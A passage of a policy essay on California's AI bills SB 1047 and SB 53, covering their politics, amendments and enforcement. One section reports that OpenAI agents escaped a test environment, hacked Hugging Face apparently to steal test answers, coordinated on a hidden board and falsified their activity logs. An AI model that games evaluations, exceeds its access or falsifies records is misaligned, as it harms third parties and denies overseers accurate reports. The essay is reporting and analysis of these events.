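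Kevin Frazier, one of the hosts, compared polls about AI to asking people whether quasars will end the world, because nobody knows the answer but the idea sounds scary. Wiener said voters cared less about AI than about housing, health care or climate change. Persuading more of the public would therefore have done little for the next bill.

Alexander thought access to the governor had decided the outcome. He wrote that the bill's opponents had spent decades building political influence, while the AI safety movement was young and cared about too many other things to help a governor survive a recall. On this view, anyone planning another bill would need to involve Newsom's office before the final vote.

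He also concluded that concessions had achieved nothing, because the large companies ignored them. Anthropic's August 2024 letter instead blamed supporters for recognizing the harm of needless burdens too late. It warned that one of the worst things that could happen to the field was for people to associate preventing catastrophes with illogical rules. The two explanations can both be true, because a company that had denounced the bill in June had little reason to change sides in August, even if the same amendments might have kept it neutral in February.

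Wiener's account makes the timing look harder to fix, because asking for comments early does not help much if the people asked expect the bill to fail. He told the podcast that he had texted the 2023 outline to venture capitalists and technology executives, and had sent a draft of SB 1047 to people who later opposed it. Few replied, and some of those who did thought it looked reasonable. He remembered three months of near silence after he introduced the bill, until a few prominent accounts on X attacked it. That is slightly exaggerated, since a think tank and the California Chamber of Commerce had both objected by early April.

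Dean Ball thought the bill covered too much. In Hyperdimensional, he listed its liability rules, customer checks, auditing industry, whistleblower protections and public cloud, and said the public had seriously debated only the first. Kohler and Klaus (2024) likewise thought "arguably extraneous provisions" such as the perjury penalties had attracted criticism to the bill, in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

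Kohler and Klaus drew four lessons of their own:

- Opponents should say how severe, likely and imminent they think the harms are, and supporters should say how far they would restrict models to prevent them.
- Future bills should keep SB 1047's "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own precautions but must disclose enough for others to check them.
- Negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care, so the debate should be about standards for meeting that duty.
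- Annual audits and statements of compliance deserved more attention, because they could help such standards to develop.

Wiener followed the second lesson in SB 53 but abandoned the fourth. The third lesson made it easier for him to give up the duty of care, because people harmed by a careless developer could still sue under existing law.

Alexander also thought the fight was useful because it put both sides' beliefs about AI on record before the technology's effects were clear, so nobody could later deny which side they had taken. Wiener agreed that the bill had started an important conversation, but said supporters and opponents had both described a much bigger bill than the one he wrote. He said the experience was "exceptionally painful" and that he lost some of his own supporters over it.

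### An alliance, smaller bills or a ballot measure

On X, Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which is close to the effective altruism movement, raised the most ambitious option. He asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" for one large AI bill that would combine SB 1047 with rules addressing the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Alexander was open to this and proposed comparing what the left and the technology industry each offered, then taking the better deal.

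Ball urged the opposite course of splitting SB 1047 and working on audits, whistleblowers or transparency separately. He feared that a broad alliance would produce rules for every use of AI. Such rules usually start with "high-stakes" uses, he wrote, but officials define those so broadly that they cover most of the economy. The American definition of critical infrastructure, for example, already includes casinos and ballparks.

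Some supporters discussed a ballot measure, which would have bypassed the governor, but others begged them not to try. Favourable polls made the idea attractive, though an advertising campaign could have changed voters' minds. A ballot measure would also have been a poor way to regulate a fast-changing technology, because California's legislature generally can't amend a law voters have passed unless the measure allows it or voters approve the change.

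Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was close to what Ball had recommended. It initially kept only the two parts of SB 1047 that Wiener considered least controversial, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. Ball later called the bill a "victory for reasonable voices", according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*.

The broad coalition survived too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of supporters included the state's labour federation, the service employees' union, the Iron Workers, Common Sense Media and several parents' groups, but not SAG-AFTRA or the National Organization for Women. They did not get the large bill that Wiblin had described. Labour's clearest gain was three of the 14 seats on the body that would plan CalCompute, so Ball's fear about what such allies would want in return did not come true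 in this case.

The allies may have mattered more in Washington. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, said it had led five open letters against the ban, together representing more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1, so SB 53 could go ahead.

### The governor's expert group

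The group of experts that Newsom announced with his veto became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Wiener, two of the three had opposed SB 1047 and the third was more sympathetic to it.

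The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in June. The report did not endorse a particular bill. Its central principle was "trust but verify". Kohler and Klaus, at Cuéllar's think tank, had used the same phrase eight months earlier to describe SB 1047.

The group argued for transparency on the grounds that developers know more about their models' dangers than anyone else. It compared them to tobacco companies, which had concealed their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. It wanted to require developers to report serious incidents and to allow users to report them too. It also wanted whistleblower protections to cover dangerous but legal conduct, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy. It stressed the value of independent evaluation.

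The group thought no single measure was enough to decide which developers to regulate. It warned against thresholds based on company size, because small companies could build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had.

Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 for lacking an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. The report was the analysis he had asked for, and it supported action. The group wrote that evidence had grown between the draft and final versions that models could help novices with weapons of mass destruction and might escape human control. Much of the report's advice resembled parts of SB 1047, but it came from the governor's own appointees, including one of that bill's best-known critics. That probably made it much harder for him to veto a bill that followed the advice.

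### How Wiener rebuilt the bill and then narrowed it

In July 2025 Wiener added safety plans and incident reports to SB 53, drawing on the group's work. Encode and Economic Security California Action returned as sponsors, and the Secure AI Project, another AI safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Encode gave no reason for the change in its announcement. Nathan Calvin, who had explained SB 1047 for the fund, was Encode's general counsel by then.

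On the podcast, Wiener described his SB 1047 as "a liability law", under which a company that skipped its tests would be exposed to liability if something went wrong. "That didn't fly", he said, so he made SB 53 a transparency law.

The July version still had more force than the law Newsom signed. Amendments at the end of August and on 5 September changed it in several ways:

- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
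- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The heavier duties applied to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- The theft of a model or a loss of control over it became reportable only if somebody was hurt or killed.
- The attorney general lost the power to change which developers the law covered. The Department of Technology would instead recommend changes to the legislature.

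One change in the final text made the law stricter by lowering the number of people a catastrophe had to involve from 100 to 50. Bauer-Kahan had asked Wiener why the number was 100.

Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, said the September changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025). Wiener said he could not remember many of the details, and his staff would not say who had asked for which edit. But he had described the main changes at a hearing, including the smaller penalty and the attorney general's lost power, according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

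Wiener had complained in 2024 that Newsom's office would not negotiate. In 2025 it did, and SB 53 became weaker. Advocates had gained the access they thought they had lacked, but so had the companies. Nobody has shown which of the late cuts the governor required before he would sign.

### The two bills compared

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations |
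| Developers with the main duties | All developers of covered models | Those with revenue over $500 million |
| Catastrophe | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Safety plan | Published with redactions; the attorney general can see the full text | Published with redactions; no state right to see the full text |
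| Standard of safety | Reasonable care, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | None; the developer must follow its own plan |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some incidents that only raise the risk | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; most require actual harm |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
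| Audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Fines | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30%, but only after harm or under imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need for harm |
| CalCompute | Plan only, if the state funds it | Plan only, if the state funds it |

SB 53 also dropped the requirement that cloud companies check their customers. It added a requirement that every developer publish a report when it releases a new model. In that report, large developers must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved in them. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

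Wiener described some of these duties inaccurately on the podcast. He said smaller developers had to publish a summary of their safety policy, but the final text only requires them to give basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. He also agreed with the hosts that a company with no safety policy could simply say so. For large developers, that would probably be a violation, because the law requires them to write a plan and follow it.

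SB 53's penalties are stricter than SB 1047's in one respect. If a large developer published no plan and nobody was hurt, SB 1047 allowed only a court order. SB 53 allows a fine, which is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. But a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to the full duties, and a company can avoid it by publishing a plan with weak tests and carrying them out. Under SB 1047, a court could have found the same plan careless.

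SB 53 sets fines for breaches such as hiding an incident or ignoring the safety plan, but it sets no penalty for deaths. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million fine for an event that killed 50 people came to $20,000 per life, which is misleading because the fine is not for the deaths. Victims' families could still sue under ordinary law. Senator Scott Wiener's office confirmed in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* that the bill created no new liability for harm.

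SB 53's whistleblower rules also cover less than their reputation suggests. Wiener stressed that they protect people who report dangers even when no law has been broken. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported critics' view that late amendments had severely weakened the protections. A software engineer outside the safety team who learns of a dangerous but legal experiment has no protection under SB 53. If the same engineer reports that the company lied in its safety plan, California's general whistleblower law should apply, since such lies are illegal.

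### The companies' response and Newsom's signature

Registered opposition fell from 165 companies and organisations for SB 1047, by the San Francisco Public Press's count, to nine on the Assembly committee's list for SB 53. Four of the nine would have dropped their opposition in return for amendments. Andreessen Horowitz was not on that list, although a firm can oppose a bill without registering.

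The California Chamber of Commerce, one of the four, had said in 2024 that no amendment could fix SB 1047. In 2025 it thanked Wiener for his changes and asked for more, including 60 days to correct a violation before any fine. It also argued against the $500 million threshold by quoting the expert group's warning about company size.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and gave Wiener's office technical help. In its letter of support, the company contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It already published a safety policy and feared that, without a law, competition would tempt developers to disclose less. Its support involved a compromise, because SB 53 contains very few of the stronger incentives, such as liability, that it had wanted in August 2024. It had written then that transparency alone would let companies announce very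 weak precautions and face only public disapproval.

OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal rule as a substitute if that rule is at least as strict. Meta called the bill a step towards the balanced regulation it wanted, while it was setting up a political fund to resist AI rules. Google took no public position.

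These reactions qualify Alexander's lesson about concessions. The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 won over almost nobody, but SB 53, which was narrower from the start, faced little organised resistance. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7, compared with 48 to 16 for SB 1047. The final Senate vote, 29 to 8, was nearly the same as for SB 1047.

In his signing statement, Newsom said that the law protected Californians while "pressing the federal government to act on national standards". He also had other reasons to sign. The bill followed the advice of his own experts, his office had helped to shape it, and a leading developer had asked for it. It left out the liability, audits and shutdown rule that had alarmed the industry.

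SB 53 did not address Governor Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 overlooked small, dangerous models. A startup with little revenue and a very expensive model would have faced SB 1047's full duties, but it has only light ones under SB 53. Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 therefore strengthens the suspicion that small models were never his main concern.

### The law's first serious test

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. That summer, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had broken out of an internal cybersecurity test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test's answers. The agents had exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 of them found a hidden message board, about 700 joined the attack, and agents falsified parts of their activity logs.

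At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had been injured, so it did not count as a loss of control under the law.

Another clause might have applied. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but it excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and one could argue that falsifying logs was a different behaviour. The state would still have had to show the higher risk. The office's reading is defensible, but the wording did not clearly require it.

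Wiener said that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he was probably right about its reporting rule. The rule did not require an injury, so behaviour that no user had requested could have been reportable if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm and the model was large enough.

It is much less certain whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Calvin said the bill would have started mandatory audits and required companies to do more to guard against losses of control. But the first audits would have been due only that year, possibly before the state had written its rules for them. The bill also exempted models that a company used only for evaluation from its pre-release duties, and this exemption may have covered the models in this test.

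The public learned about the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it and let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate under limits the company set. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. SB 1047 would have required an auditor with a broader task, checking whether the company was complying with the law.

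OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed other cases of agents gaining unauthorised access to outside systems, and SB 53 did not require reports of those either. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The emergency office told critics that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

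### Whether the narrower law was a success

People who favoured a narrow law can point out that New York and Illinois have passed similar ones. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* made a similar case but said the law's value would depend on how well California enforced it and kept its definition of a frontier model current. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may need fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and SB 53 would then not cover them until the legislature amended it.

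Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, called SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. They wanted California to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen outside assessment. They also had ties to the AI industry, as Cuéllar, a coauthor, had since moved to Anthropic, and Ball, who advised them, had moved to OpenAI.

Critics of the narrow law can point to the Hugging Face attack. Wiener told Mission Local that events had proved him right. He was then running for Pelosi's seat in Congress, with substantial support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack refuted the claim that AI systems escaping their developers' control was science fiction, but it did not show that they could cause mass casualties, the main danger SB 1047 addressed. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna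 still wanted federal regulation.

The attack is stronger evidence against the late amendment requiring that somebody be hurt than against the decision to write a transparency law. Without that requirement, the agents' escape might well have counted as a reportable loss of control. Alternative wording was available in September 2025, because New York's legislature had already passed a bill covering incidents that only raised the risk of serious harm. Nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed SB 53 with that wording.

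Losing audits looks like the more serious concession. Early in 2026, Wiener predicted that audits might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. They returned sooner, at least in part, when the state adopted laws that September setting what Newsom's office considers the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, as reported in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A former OpenAI employee had estimated that SB 1047 would have advanced state policy by about two years, which seems about right for audits.

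### Federal bills that would override SB 53

Two proposals in Congress could stop California from enforcing SB 53. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft applies to laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and that description fits SB 53 well. Large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law, so Californians would keep some protections, but the state could not strengthen its rules after an incident like the one at OpenAI.

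The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that opposed the draft, polled both members' districts. Its *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported that 56 percent of likely voters in Obernolte's district and 63 percent in Trahan's were against weakening state laws on catastrophic risk. Few people favour "weakening" protection from a catastrophe, so the wording probably raised these figures, as with the polls on SB 1047.

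Senate negotiators were working on a stricter federal law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models. The draft too would override state laws. It is closer in substance to SB 1047 than to SB 53 because it would hold developers responsible for how careful they are as well as for what they disclose.
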